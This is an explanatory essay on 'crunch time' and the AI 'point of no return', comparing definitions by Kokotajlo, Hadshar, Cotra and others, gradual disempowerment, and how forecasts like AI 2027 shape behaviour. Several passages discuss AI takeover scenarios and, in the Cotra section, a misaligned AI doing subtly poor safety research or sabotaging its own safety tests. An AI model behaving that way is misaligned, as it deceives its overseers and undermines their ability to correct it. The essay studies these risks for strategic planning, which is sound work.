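Another reader asked who would declare that crunch time had started. Without an agreed signal, people could spend much of the period arguing about whether it had started. A two-month argument would use up a third of a six-month final crunch time. Most of Tyre's suggestions take little effort and would be useful anyway, so people can follow many of them without knowing the date. But they need a signal for anything they can only do once, such as leaving a job or spending an endowment.

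Tyre later regretted the name "final crunch time". Readers tended to drop the word "final", which blurred Yudkowsky's point that crunch time was already under way. Tyre considered "AI endgame" instead, but thought it suggested the last steps of a grand strategy, whereas he pictured people frantically trying to understand events and improvise a passable solution.

Some people who model takeoff define crunch time as the period from when AI can automate a small but significant share of economic tasks to when it can automate the whole economy. Forecasters could estimate this period more easily than Tyre's version, and it would probably last several years. However, anyone who plans around it is again using the economy as a proxy for control, and people could lose control partway through.

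### Kokotajlo's crucial period and his replacement for the point of no return

In his 2020 essay against economic metrics, Kokotajlo used the term "crucial period" for the time leading up to the first major potential AI-induced point of no return. Because the point of no return only has to be potential, the period ends there whether or not people lose control. For example, the release of the first AI system that could take over if it were misaligned would end the crucial period, even if the system later turned out to be harmless.

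Kokotajlo thought that strategists should care about five conditions in this period, including the ones he used to define a slow takeoff:

- **Warning shots:** whether AI causes smaller failures that alert people to the danger.
- **Heterogeneity:** how much AI systems differ from one another. If most of them are close relatives of one model, they may all have the same flaw.
- **Risk awareness:** how seriously companies, governments and the public take the danger.
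- **Multipolarity:** whether many projects are close to the lead or only one or two.
- **Craziness:** how strange and fast-changing the world has already become.

These conditions affect which plans could work. Imagine two worlds in which the crucial period runs from 2030 to 2032. In one, an AI system causes a serious accident in 2030, governments are frightened, and only two companies have advanced systems. Someone who has spent years designing a safety agreement might get both companies to sign it. In the other, there is no accident and a dozen projects are racing. The same person would probably do better to help a few of the projects with their security. She couldn't work out which world to prepare for from a forecast of the dates alone.

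By September 2022 Kokotajlo wanted a different concept, and he published a short post called "Replacement for PONR concept". This change seems to have led to a definition of crunch time based on how people should divide their effort. Crunch time is the period in which direct effects become relatively more important than P2B. P2B is his abbreviation for "plan to P2B better", a deliberately circular name for getting into a better position to plan and act later, for example by studying, saving money or recruiting allies.

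The point of no return is when a group has lost most of its influence, while crunch time in this sense begins when the group should start using that influence. Suppose the student considering a doctorate would finish in 2032, a year before the point of no return. If the best opportunities to influence AI companies come between 2030 and 2033, she would spend most of that period writing a thesis.

This definition also avoids Stein-Perlman's complaint that influence may decline without crossing a threshold, because a group only has to compare two uses of its time, not decide when "most" influence has gone. But observers still couldn't score a forecast of when the result of that comparison will change. The result also varies between people. A retired official with many government contacts may have nothing left to gain from preparation, whereas an undergraduate may have a great deal to gain.

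### Hadshar's distribution of decisions

Rose Hadshar liked the P2B definition but questioned whether there will be a crunch time at all. Her *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (2023) starts with all the decisions that affect how transformative AI turns out. Decisions get more weight if they matter more or are easier to influence. If we place them on a timeline, crunch time is a period when a lot of this weight is concentrated.

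A commenter's candidates for the decisions included OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the choice of what to reward a system for during training, the passing of laws, and a company's response to a misbehaving AI system. Different people make each of these decisions, which can take anywhere from an afternoon to years.

Multiplying importance by ease of influence shows why both are necessary, though Hadshar doesn't give a formula. Suppose a company's decision to start a dangerous training run has an importance of 10, but an outside researcher has only a 1% chance of changing it. Its weight for her is 0.1. A decision about which safety tests the law requires might have an importance of only 2, but if she has a 20% chance of changing it, its weight is 0.4. She should care more about the law, even though the training run does more to determine the future. For the company's chief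 scientist, who might have a 50% chance of stopping the run, the order is reversed. Past decisions have no weight, however important they were, because no one can change them.

In the following hypothetical case, almost all the opportunity to influence the outcome falls within eight months. From 2027 to 2032, companies and governments steadily make modest decisions about hiring, research grants and safety standards. In early 2033, one company's AI systems become able to do all its research. Over the next eight months, its managers decide how much of this work to devote to safety, whether to tell the government, and whether to let the systems manage their own security. Officials decide whether to intervene. None of them has a settled policy, so a trusted adviser could change their minds. By the end of the year, the AI systems are beyond anyone's control and people have no important decisions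 left to make.

In a case without a peak, companies and governments hand over authority gradually. AI systems take over customer service in 2028, most chip design in 2030, and much of computer security and military planning by 2034. Managers could refuse each time, but refusing gets harder as more other work relies on AI. A campaigner can achieve the most at the beginning and slightly less as time passes, and she can't point to a year when the important decisions began.

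A peak in influence and a gradual decline call for different plans. Suppose a year of training takes someone away from direct work but makes her 25% more productive in every later year. If all years matter equally, the training is worthwhile only if she will have more than four years of influence left afterwards. But if the last year matters five times as much as any other, the training is worthwhile even when only that year remains, because it adds the equivalent of 1.25 ordinary years of work and she gave up only one. So a peak can be a reason to keep preparing until shortly before it starts, while someone whose influence is gradually declining should stop much sooner.

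Hadshar thought that if a peak is likely enough, the concept would help people decide when to switch from preparing to acting, summarise complicated evidence, and coordinate with each other. But she listed several ways it could mislead them. There might be no peak, either because influence declines gradually, as in the campaigner's case, or because the most important decisions have already been made. There might also be several peaks, and people who had spent all their money and energy on the first would have little left for the next.

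The peak could also come at different times for different professions. She thought individuals' distributions were unlikely to differ wildly, but that people in government and people in AI companies could plausibly have fairly different ones. For example, a company might make the important decisions about a new design a year before politicians first debate it. People could then speak of crunch time for AI policy staff in Washington, or for a particular area of safety research, but a single date for everyone would be wrong for many people.

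Even a sharp peak is of little use if nobody recognises it. Hadshar contrasted a world where someone's probability that crunch time is happening jumps from 5% to 65% with one where it stays at 48% indefinitely, and she might never feel justified in leaving her job. Key facts may be private to one company, people may have incentives to believe convenient things, and AI may be making the news harder to interpret. Beliefs may also differ widely, and a crunch time that only one company knows about would be very different from one that most of the world has noticed.

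Hadshar had seen no work on which concrete signs would show that crunch time was beginning, and she wanted someone to do it. She was also enthusiastic about plans prepared in advance and kept "in drawers" until a particular event happens. Such plans are useful even if crunch time never comes. For example, a company that has already decided how to respond if it catches a model sabotaging its own safety tests can act on that decision during crunch time or ten years before it.

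### Time gained now and time gained near the end

If some months matter much more than others, people who can delay dangerous AI have to consider which months they are adding. In *Slowing AI*, Stein-Perlman thinks that time near the end is roughly more valuable than time before it, but that the difference depends on what people want the time for and is hard to estimate.

Safety researchers would get more from a month near the end because they would have more powerful models to help them and a clearer idea of what the dangerous systems will be like. Companies could also spend the extra resources needed to make a system safe (the "alignment tax"), which they can't do until the system exists. Governments would probably be more aware of the risk. On the other hand, many more people would be trying to influence events, so each might have less effect, and the world might be changing too fast for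 anyone to follow. Many of these differences depend on whether the people involved realise they are near the end.

Stein-Perlman argues that there is "largely" no trade-off between slowing AI now and slowing it later. For instance, a law that slows dangerous AI today would mostly make similar laws more likely in the future. People do still have to divide their working time between slowing AI now and preparing to slow it later.

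The main exception is a leading company's head start. Suppose the company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If it pauses for four months today and the rival carries on, it will be only two months ahead when it builds a dangerous system. The pause gains it four months of ordinary time, but leaves it at most two months of crunch time, instead of six, to make the system safe before the rival catches up.

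Policies differ in how they affect the lead. A temporary ban on training runs above a fixed size would hold back the leaders while others caught up. Higher prices for computing power would slow everyone by roughly the same amount. If companies kept their research ideas from spreading, followers would slow down more than leaders. Stein-Perlman recommends that anyone slowing AI now try to preserve the lead, because a lead also makes it easier for the few companies at the front to coordinate. But the six months in the example are valuable only if the company would use them for safety, and its managers might prefer to stay ahead.

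### Cotra's window

Ajeya Cotra, by then at the AI testing organisation METR, gave crunch time a more definite beginning and end in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (re-run by The Cognitive Revolution as *It's Crunch Time*). In her account, it begins when AI systems automate AI research and development, and ends when superintelligence that people can't control arrives. She thinks it could last a year or less.

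AI companies broadly plan to use this window to have AI help make AI safe. For a short time, they would have an enormous supply of capable AI labour that they could still control. Cotra thinks they would need to redirect much of it from making AI more capable to protecting people. This work would include alignment research, defences against biological and cyber attacks, and better ways for societies to make decisions.

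If a company's AI systems can do ten years of research in one year, assigning 10% of them to protection produces about one year's worth of protective research. Assigning half produces five years' worth and also slows the other work, which keeps the window open for longer. These figures are optimistic because some research steps have to wait for others, but they show how much the share matters.

The plan might fail because the company can't rely on its AI systems to do the work. It needs help with alignment because it isn't sure those systems are aligned. A misaligned system could do poor safety research that looks good, or recommend a method that leaves its own goals intact. People can check some results, such as a patch for a software flaw, much more easily than a new theory of why a superintelligent system will remain honest. This makes the plan more promising for computer security than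 for alignment.

Cotra's other worry is that companies won't follow through. When she gave the interview, none had promised to redirect any particular fraction of its AI labour. Companies would be most tempted to break even a firm promise during the window, when one that moved half its AI labour to safety might fall behind a rival within weeks. Companies might also stop selling access to their best systems. Universities, charities and governments could then have money for protective work but lack AI good enough to do it.

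People outside the companies could prepare by securing that access in advance. Cotra suggested that charitable foundations might have to move from paying researchers' salaries to paying for AI systems to run. A foundation that takes six months to review applications would have to work much faster, because otherwise half the window might pass before it made its first grant. Some protective measures also have to start before the window opens, because they depend on steps that AI research can't speed up much. AI might design a better air filter in a day, but people would still have to build factories and install the filters in hospitals.

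Researchers disagree about how useful it is to do the research itself before crunch time. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two simple models. In the additive model, humans and AIs contribute separately to one total. In the multiplicative model, people become managers of AI researchers, and progress is limited by how well they can direct and judge the work.

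Suppose human researchers contribute 1 unit and AI contributes 100. In the additive model the total is 101, and doubling the human contribution raises it by about 1%, to 102. In the multiplicative model the total is 100, and doubling the human contribution raises it to 200. So if AI can do safety research on its own, as in the additive model, most of what people discover now will hardly matter later. If it needs expert direction, as in the multiplicative model, people should spend the years before crunch time developing ambitious ideas and the judgement to recognise a good result.

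The multiplicative model fits Cotra's worry about trust better, because people who can't tell good safety research from bad can't safely use a large supply of it. But the model may stop being accurate as AI improves, because systems that can run a whole research programme wouldn't need human managers to be productive. People would still need some way to check the results.

### Whether the window had opened by October 2026

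When The Cognitive Revolution re-ran Cotra's interview, it told listeners in the introduction that crunch time was "arguably here now" and encouraged them to get involved soon. Several figures that AI companies published in 2026 seem to support that view of the timing. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

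OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It meant a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

These are large changes in a few months, but they fall well short of Cotra's starting point. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and OpenAI's staff still set its research priorities. OpenAI's agents needed human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The companies also assessed their own progress, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to rate how much of the work those models led.

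A figure of 26% may also imply much less acceleration than it seems to. If AI did 26% of the work on a project instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, the project would take 74% as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because researchers have to wait for experiments to run. But if the rest of the work is a bottleneck, most of the acceleration comes at the end, so the share of automated work could rise for a long time before Cotra's window opened, and the window could then open quite suddenly.

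Independent evidence on the quality of the work is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish how often AI research fails, but they suggest that coding an experiment is easier to automate than deciding which experiment would answer the question. The 80% figure for merged code measures only the coding.

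If AI had already greatly accelerated research, models should also be improving faster. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, which is at most slightly faster than the trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. However, companies take months to turn research into a released model, so an acceleration that began in the summer of 2026 might not show up in the scores until 2027.

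By Cotra's definition, crunch time had probably not begun by October 2026, though someone who uses the P2B definition could reasonably think it had. Even by Cotra's definition, it could begin soon. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave about a 30% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by 2027, and about a 60% chance by the end of 2028. A 30% chance of automated research by 2027 makes a five-year qualification a risky investment, even though people still do most of the research.

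Ruthenis raises a more basic objection in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*. He doesn't think we are in crunch time. He argues that deep learning, the method behind current AI, needs far more data than people do to develop each ability, and tends to learn the shallowest ability that fits the data. He therefore finds it hard to picture current methods killing everyone, even if AI systems automated AI research and quickly pushed those methods to their limits.

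If he is right, automated research could arrive without starting Cotra's window, because the loop would stop short of uncontrollable superintelligence. Growth in the automated share of research wouldn't refute his argument, since he allows for full automation. His argument is weakest where it assumes that automated researchers would keep to current methods. Human researchers invented deep learning, and AI systems that could do all of their work might invent something better. The rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study are some evidence that the systems of mid-2026 couldn't yet do so.

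People outside the companies would probably learn late that the window had opened. Anthropic published its August figure in mid-September, and no law required it to choose that measure or report it again. If the window lasts a year, a similar delay would mean that a foundation or government lost several weeks before it could begin to respond. They might not hear about a two-month window until it was nearly over.

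## The case that no single date exists

Cotra's window has an end, even if outsiders can't see it coming. Kokotajlo's point of no return and Ord's deadline for solving alignment are also supposed to exist whether or not anyone can identify them. A more basic objection is that no such date exists until someone says how they would try to prevent the catastrophe, and different plans can give dates decades apart.

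### The planner's map

This objection comes from the comments under *The date of AI Takeover*. The critic was almost certainly Zack M. Davis, since LessWrong's *2020 Review* lists a $100 prize to him for reviewing the post. He accepted Kokotajlo's practical point that people have to intervene before an outcome happens, but was annoyed by what he called the mind projection fallacy, the mistake of treating a feature of your own thinking as a feature of the world. For example, a driver who calls a road unfamiliar is describing her own knowledge, since other people drive it every day.

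Davis thought Kokotajlo's title compares two very different things. The day AI takes over would be a physical event, and a future historian could record exactly when it happened. The point of no return depends on what would have happened if people had acted differently, so the historian would have to imagine many alternative histories, and the date she chose would depend on which attempts she included.

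He illustrated this with a falling ball that has a mass of 1 kg. When does it become too late to stop the ball from hitting the ground? The question has no answer yet, because it doesn't mention any way of stopping the ball. Suppose someone has a net that breaks if it catches anything with too much momentum, which is mass multiplied by speed. If the ball starts from rest and we ignore air resistance, its momentum after *t* seconds is:

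momentum = 1 kg × 9.8 m/s² × *t* s = 9.8*t* kg·m/s

A net that can stop 19.6 kg·m/s has to catch the ball within 2 seconds, and a net that can stop 29.4 kg·m/s has to catch it within 3. (Davis gave the net's strength in units of force, but the force of gravity on the ball stays the same as it falls, while its momentum grows.) A ball dropped from 100 metres hits the ground after about 4.5 seconds if nothing stops it. The point of no return therefore comes at a different time for each net, even though the time of impact is the same.

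Davis concluded that nobody can use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, because that point depends on the net. Someone who hears that the point of no return is at 2 seconds might decide that a net arriving at 2.5 seconds is useless, even though a net that could stop 24.5 kg·m/s would still work. Similarly, someone who hears that the point of no return for AI is 2033 might abandon a plan that would take effect in 2034. That would be a mistake if the forecaster had only considered weaker plans.

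For the ball, we can avoid the problem by asking how strong a net would have to be at each moment. The required strength rises by 9.8 kg·m/s every second, and anyone can compare it with the nets they have. Nobody can calculate the equivalent for AI, and it might not rise steadily. Another commenter under Kokotajlo's post described two possibilities. People might be able to steer a little way from catastrophe today and less tomorrow, until only a miracle would help. Or they might understand too little to do much today, and be able to do more as they learn what the problem looks like. In the second case, a group's influence could be greatest shortly before the group loses it.

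### Whether influence ends all at once

Davis also argued that influence in the real world is too complicated to have an identifiable point of no return, and that if it did have one, that would be surprising and need explaining. He told Kokotajlo that someone pessimistic about alignment should think most of the loss has already happened. In his view, people lost some influence when OpenAI was founded, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment in 1960, and even when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Another commenter suggested that if nobody can align AI, the point of no return was 1837, because Charles Babbage could have kept quiet about his plans for a computing machine.

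These examples are partly jokes, but each describes a time when people could have done something that is no longer possible, and it is hard to see why any one of them should count as the point of no return. Kokotajlo's reply that the date is relative to a group and its present influence rules out Babbage and the Greeks, because nobody alive today ever had the influence that was lost then. However, this only identifies whose influence counts. A group usually has several ways to reduce risk, and they may stop working at different times.

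Suppose a group could reduce the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points in total through three projects. One stops being possible in 2028, another in 2032 and the last in 2035. The table shows two ways of dividing the ten points among the projects.

| | Lost in 2028 | Lost in 2032 | Lost in 2035 | More than half gone by | At least 80% gone by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project matters most | 8 points | 1 point | 1 point | 2028 | 2028 |
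| All three matter similarly | 4 points | 3 points | 3 points | 2032 | 2035 |

If one project matters most, Kokotajlo's definition gives 2028 whether "most" means just over half or 80%. If the projects matter about equally, the date moves by three years depending on which meaning of "most" is used, a choice that has nothing to do with AI. A single date is therefore a good summary when most of a group's influence disappears at the same time.

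That could plausibly happen if an AI system became able to defeat any human attempt to correct it, which would end most projects at once. Its developer couldn't retrain it, the government couldn't shut down its data centres, and it wouldn't matter what voters wanted. Davis's historical examples don't count against this, because influence could decline slowly for two centuries and then collapse.

Even then, people would have to start different projects at different times. Suppose such a system will arrive in January 2035. A company that needs one month to cancel a release could wait until December 2034, but a government that needs three years to make chip controls effective would have to begin by January 2032.

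### The toy-model defence

Another commenter under *The date of AI Takeover* agreed that it makes no sense to treat the point of no return as a literal point in time, but defended it as a toy model, a deliberate simplification. The commenter argued that people who assume they will keep their influence until AI kills them will make nonsensical plans, and that the toy model corrects that assumption.

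The defender also admitted that the date depends on what we mean by saying people "could" do something. In one sense, they could always prevent the catastrophe by typing out the code for a safe superintelligence. Nobody knows what to type, but typing it is physically possible, so in this sense there is basically no point of no return. To get a useful date, we have to count only what people know how to do or could realistically learn in time. A discovery in alignment research could then move the date later, just as a stronger net would.

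Davis imagined a superintelligence looking back on its own rise, and he doubted that it could give a single time for the point of no return. The defender agreed, but thought the AI's records would still contain information about people's ability to plan. At first, the AI wouldn't have understood its situation or known how to take control. Later it would have, and in between it would have been unsure what humans could do. This change would be a fact about the AI rather than about anyone's plans, though it might take a long time, and people could still have options that the AI hadn't thought of.

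Davis had called the dispute a substantive difference in worldview, but he later told the defender that they didn't disagree about anything substantive. His remaining complaint was that a post should state explicitly that it uses a toy model. Kokotajlo offered to add the words "As a clarifying toy model" if the post went further in the review. He still thought that most readers already knew influence depends on who is planning, and that the point wasn't very relevant to his argument.

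The defence works for the career advice in the original post. The student whose research will start to matter in 2036 doesn't need an exact date to know she should check whether she will still have any influence by then. But Kokotajlo later gave probabilities for an AI-induced point of no return within five years and by 2036, and a toy model isn't enough for that. Forecasters would have to name the interventions as well as the group to make forecasts like these comparable.

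### Hard and soft points of no return

The last time that humans can meaningfully affect the course of the future depends on what they are trying to prevent. According to one LessWrong commenter, it is already too late to prevent the spread of AI that understands human language, but there is still a long time left to prevent machines from producing computing infrastructure from raw materials without human help.

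The deadline for stopping a model's release can be sharp, depending on how the developer releases it. Once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it), other people can copy them and nobody can recall every copy. If the developer instead keeps the weights on its own computers and only sells access, it can still withdraw the model months later.

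Halting chip production has a less obvious deadline. A government could close a chip factory at any time while the factory still depends on human workers and on supplies that people control. But closing it would not remove the chips already in data centres. If those are enough to train and run an AI system that could take over, the halt comes too late, even though the government can still close the factory.

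Public opinion has no natural deadline. It can change within weeks of an accident and then change back. It can prevent a catastrophe only while companies or governments respond to it, so a campaigner's last chance depends more on politics than on what AI can do.

A 2025 LessWrong post sorts cases like these into two kinds. The hard point of no return is when AI systems become powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. The soft point is when people could still turn them off but won't want to, perhaps because the economy, armed forces or people's romantic relationships depend on them. The author thought the soft point would probably come first and be about as hard to recover from. One reader replied that the soft point had clearly been reached already.

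OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o is a small example. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew the older model from ChatGPT, but many users were attached to it and complained, so OpenAI soon brought it back for paying customers. Nothing technical had stopped the company from switching it off. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, so the users' attachment delayed the decision by about six months. A system that hospitals and power companies needed would be much harder to switch off.

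The author also defined the soft point as the time when there isn't enough geopolitical will left to turn the systems off. Geopolitical will could be lacking even if most people in every country wanted to shut a system down, because each government might refuse to go first for fear of falling behind the others. A treaty could solve that problem, but it wouldn't help if people preferred to keep the system running.

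A commenter objected that political will may be absent now, appear after a crisis and then disappear again, so it is unclear how losing it could be a point of no return. The commenter suggested that it could return if a Chinese leader decided to stop superintelligence and threatened war to get other countries to negotiate, or if voters who had lost their jobs to AI elected governments that opposed it. Neither scenario was pleasant or sure to work, and four years between elections might be too long to wait.

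The author replied that the soft point is reached only when political will can't return, because companies and governments have become so captive that nobody independent is left to govern AI. This answers the objection but makes the soft point much harder to identify, since an observer would have to know that no future accident, election or change of leader could restore that will.

As more of society comes to depend on AI, switching it off becomes more disruptive and requires more political will, while the will available goes up and down. In 2030, for example, a moderate scandal might be enough to get a system shut down. By 2040, a shutdown might interrupt food deliveries, and even a terrible accident might not be enough. Between those years, the chance of regaining control would fall without reaching zero on any particular day. A forecaster could still choose a threshold, such as a 5% chance,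 and estimate when it will be crossed, but someone who chose 1% would give a later date.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes the best-known scenario in which people lose control little by little. Companies, governments and individuals keep replacing human work and judgement with AI because it is cheaper or better, so people's influence over society declines. The scenario doesn't require an AI system that plans to seize power, or any sudden jump in AI abilities.

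Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why large social systems serve human interests as well as they do. People control these systems partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and deciding what to buy, and the systems need people in order to function. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a culture needs people to create and spread its ideas. This gives people some power even where their formal rights are weak, because they can refuse to take part.

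AI could remove much of a government's need for its citizens' cooperation. If a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages, a general strike would quickly leave it short of money, so it has a strong reason to keep workers reasonably content. If it later gets nearly all its revenue from companies run by AI, a strike would hardly affect it. It could also use AI for policing and administration, so it would no longer need thousands of people to carry out its orders. Citizens might still have the vote, but they would have lost much of their ability to make the government respect the result.

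When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others too. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to lobby for fewer restrictions on it. People who spend much of their time with AI companions may become more willing to give AI systems legal rights or authority, and new laws could then let those systems control more of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, and that people might eventually be unable to meet even their basic needs.

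AI systems that do what their users want could help those users protect their influence. A worried citizen could ask an AI adviser to explain what is happening and draft a law to prevent it. But competition could still push people to give up control. A company that keeps human managers may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that limits military AI may fear its neighbours. Each adviser could correctly recommend that its user hand over a little more authority, even though everyone would be better off if nobody did. Well-behaved AI would help people negotiate an agreement to stop, but they might still fail to reach one.

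Gradual disempowerment seems to be what Davis had in mind, since people's influence declines without any event marking its end. But if the loss becomes irreversible, there must have been an earlier period when people could have reversed it. A simple model with invented numbers shows how a smooth decline can hide a threshold. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence and AI takes away 3 points a year. With serious effort, people can win back up to 5% of their remaining influence each year.

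With 100 points, they could win back 5 a year, more than the 3 they lose. At 60 points, they could win back only 3 and would just break even. Below 60, they would lose ground however hard they tried. If they made no effort, they would reach 60 points after a little over 13 years, and nothing unusual would happen that year, because they would lose 3 points just as they had the year before.

They would also still have more than half of their original influence, so they wouldn't reach Kokotajlo's point of no return until almost 17 years had passed, more than three years after it became too late to recover. When influence declines gradually, people can therefore lose the ability to regain their power before they have lost most of it.

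The threshold still depends on the intervention, as Davis argued. If people could win back 6% a year, they could recover from anything above 50 points. If they could win back only 4%, they would have to start before they fell to 75 points, which would happen after a little over eight years. Missing the threshold might not be disastrous. A group that began its 5% effort at 59 points would still have almost 53 points forty years later, so it would have a long time to find a better method.

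The model has a point of no return because people's ability to recover shrinks along with their influence. If they could win back 4 points a year however little influence they had left, they could recover from any position. Some historical evidence supports that assumption, since workers and others with little formal power have often gained much more of it. But they often succeeded because employers needed their labour and states needed them as soldiers, and people would be losing that bargaining power in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario.

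Kulveit and colleagues want people to measure the decline, for example by tracking AI's share of economic output separately from the shares that go to human labour and to other capital. We could use such figures to see whether human influence was falling, and roughly how fast. To find the threshold, we would also need to know how much influence people could win back if they tried, and we might not learn that until they seriously tried.

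## The case against organising strategy around a forecast deadline

Even if a point of no return exists and forecasters could estimate it, people might do better not to plan around it. Some critics think the date rarely changes what anyone should do. Others worry about how people respond to a deadline. Much of the evidence on that comes from climate change, where campaigners have announced deadlines for decades.

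### Plans that don't need a date

Holly Elmore, leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in 2025 that people worried about AI spend far too much time on timelines. She campaigns through protests and lobbying to halt development of the most advanced models until it is safe to continue. In her view, it had been clear for at least two years that a catastrophe was too likely and too close, so a forecast that moves AGI from 2031 to 2029 gives her no reason to do anything differently. She thought a plan that has to change with every such revision is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing.

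Elmore had also seen people give up promising projects because the work might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and end up with something worse. She thought they were treating work as wasted if it wasn't finished by the median date, although a project can do good in every year before then, and the actual date may be later.

Suppose a campaign would reduce risk by 1 unit in its first year, 2 in its second and 3 in its third, and would keep improving after that. Someone who expects the point of no return in three years drops the campaign, spends six months finding a quicker project, and then reduces risk by 1.5 units a year. By the deadline she has reduced risk by 3.75 units, but the campaign would have reduced it by 6.

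The campaign has the advantage because it brings benefits along the way. A doctorate or a new system for monitoring AI chips may achieve nothing until it is complete, so anyone considering such a project needs at least a rough date. Elmore accepts part of this, writing that not every policy is as robust as a pause and that a good estimate can be worth making to guide someone's own work or to reach the public.

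Even pause campaigners have to choose between fast and slow projects, such as a weak law that could pass this year or a treaty that would take five. A pause makes sense at many levels of AI capability, but it can still come too late. Elmore's argument is therefore strong against adjusting strategy to every small revision of a forecast, but much weaker against having an estimate at all.

One person who replied to Elmore agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but thought better forecasts would still be very useful. They also credited forecasting research with getting people in government to pay attention to AI. Elmore doubted that timelines were good for persuading anyone, because they cause panic and lead people to quibble about the date.

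Her objection applies to forecasts of any milestone, though slightly less to forecasts of the point of no return. She complained that timelines are almost never measured in terms of the actions people can take, and Kokotajlo gave a similar reason in 2020 for wanting a different target.

### Forecasts that move the date

A forecast about AI can change what happens, unlike a forecast of an eclipse. If governments believe an early date, they may restrict AI and push the date back. Companies may decide that an enormous prize is within reach and spend more to get there first, which would bring the date forward. People who feel helpless may stop resisting, which would also bring it forward.

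In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might become superintelligent during 2027 while the United States and China race each other. In a footnote quoted in the LessWrong discussion *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, they write that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. They add, "We emphatically are not doing this".

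Authors can't control how readers react, though. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told Ross Douthat in a 2025 interview that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know. According to a Romanian news report, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, Vance seemed to refer to the scenario while talking about the arms race with China. A politician could read the scenario as a reason to slow down or as a reason to try to win the arms race, and we can't tell from one interview which effect was larger.

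In principle, forecasters can allow for the reaction to their forecast. Suppose the point of no return would come in January 2032 if nobody published a forecast, and that governments respond to a published forecast by delaying that point by half the gap between the forecast date and January 2040. If forecasters announce January 2032, governments delay it by four years, and the forecast turns out to be four years too early. If forecasters instead announce September 2034, the delay is two years and eight months, and the forecast comes true. A public forecast can therefore be accurate even though it changes the outcome. In practice, though, nobody knows how strong the reaction would be, or even whether it would delay the date or bring it forward.

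A more practical answer is to make the forecast conditional. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario. The revised dates assume that AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". They leave out any slowdown the forecast might cause, so they don't predict the actual date. But a government can use them to see what to expect if it does nothing, which it needs to know before deciding whether to act.

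Forecasters could make a point of no return conditional in the same way by asking when it would be too late if a group did nothing new. They would still have the extra difficulty that a point of no return measures a group's influence, which publishing a forecast can change directly. Risk reducers gain influence if politicians take their warning seriously, and lose some if they look foolish for issuing it.

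### When a named year passes

The title *AI 2027* gave readers a year to remember, and the authors had to explain it long before that year arrived. In January 2026, after they had released a new forecasting model, several news outlets reported a retreat. The Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, treated the scenario as a timetable. The Croatian technology site Bug, in a headline beginning *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027*, said Kokotajlo had predicted that AI would destroy humanity by 2027 and had now changed his mind. Another Croatian outlet, tportal, asked in *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* whether the AI apocalypse had been postponed.

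In AI 2027, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 but does not destroy humanity that year. In one of the scenario's two endings, it kills almost everyone in 2030. Antena 3's report put the killing in the mid-2030s.

These reports gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, an apparent delay of seven years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the mistakes behind such comparisons. Journalists had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the new model's output when every setting was at its median. Some had also presented the model's default output as Kokotajlo's view, although that output used the settings of his co-author Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of less than three years.

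The most likely single year for an event can come well before the median. In early 2026, Kokotajlo published a distribution for when AI would be as good as top experts at virtually every mental task. The most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. He spread the rest of the probability over many later years, some of them after 2050, and his median was 2030. A forecaster who names the most likely year of such a distribution thinks the event will probably come later.

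Lifland explained the choice of 2027 in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. It was roughly Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing in early 2024. By publication his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but shifting the story by even a year would have taken a lot of work, and everyone on the team still thought 2027 was among the most likely years. Another explanation from the team was that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view instead of a compromise, and that it seemed important to tell people how soon events could become extreme.

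These are sensible reasons for setting a story in 2027, but someone who saw only the title couldn't have known them. The authors stated in a front-page footnote from the start that their medians were somewhat later. They added a more prominent note in November 2025, after more than seven months of publicity.

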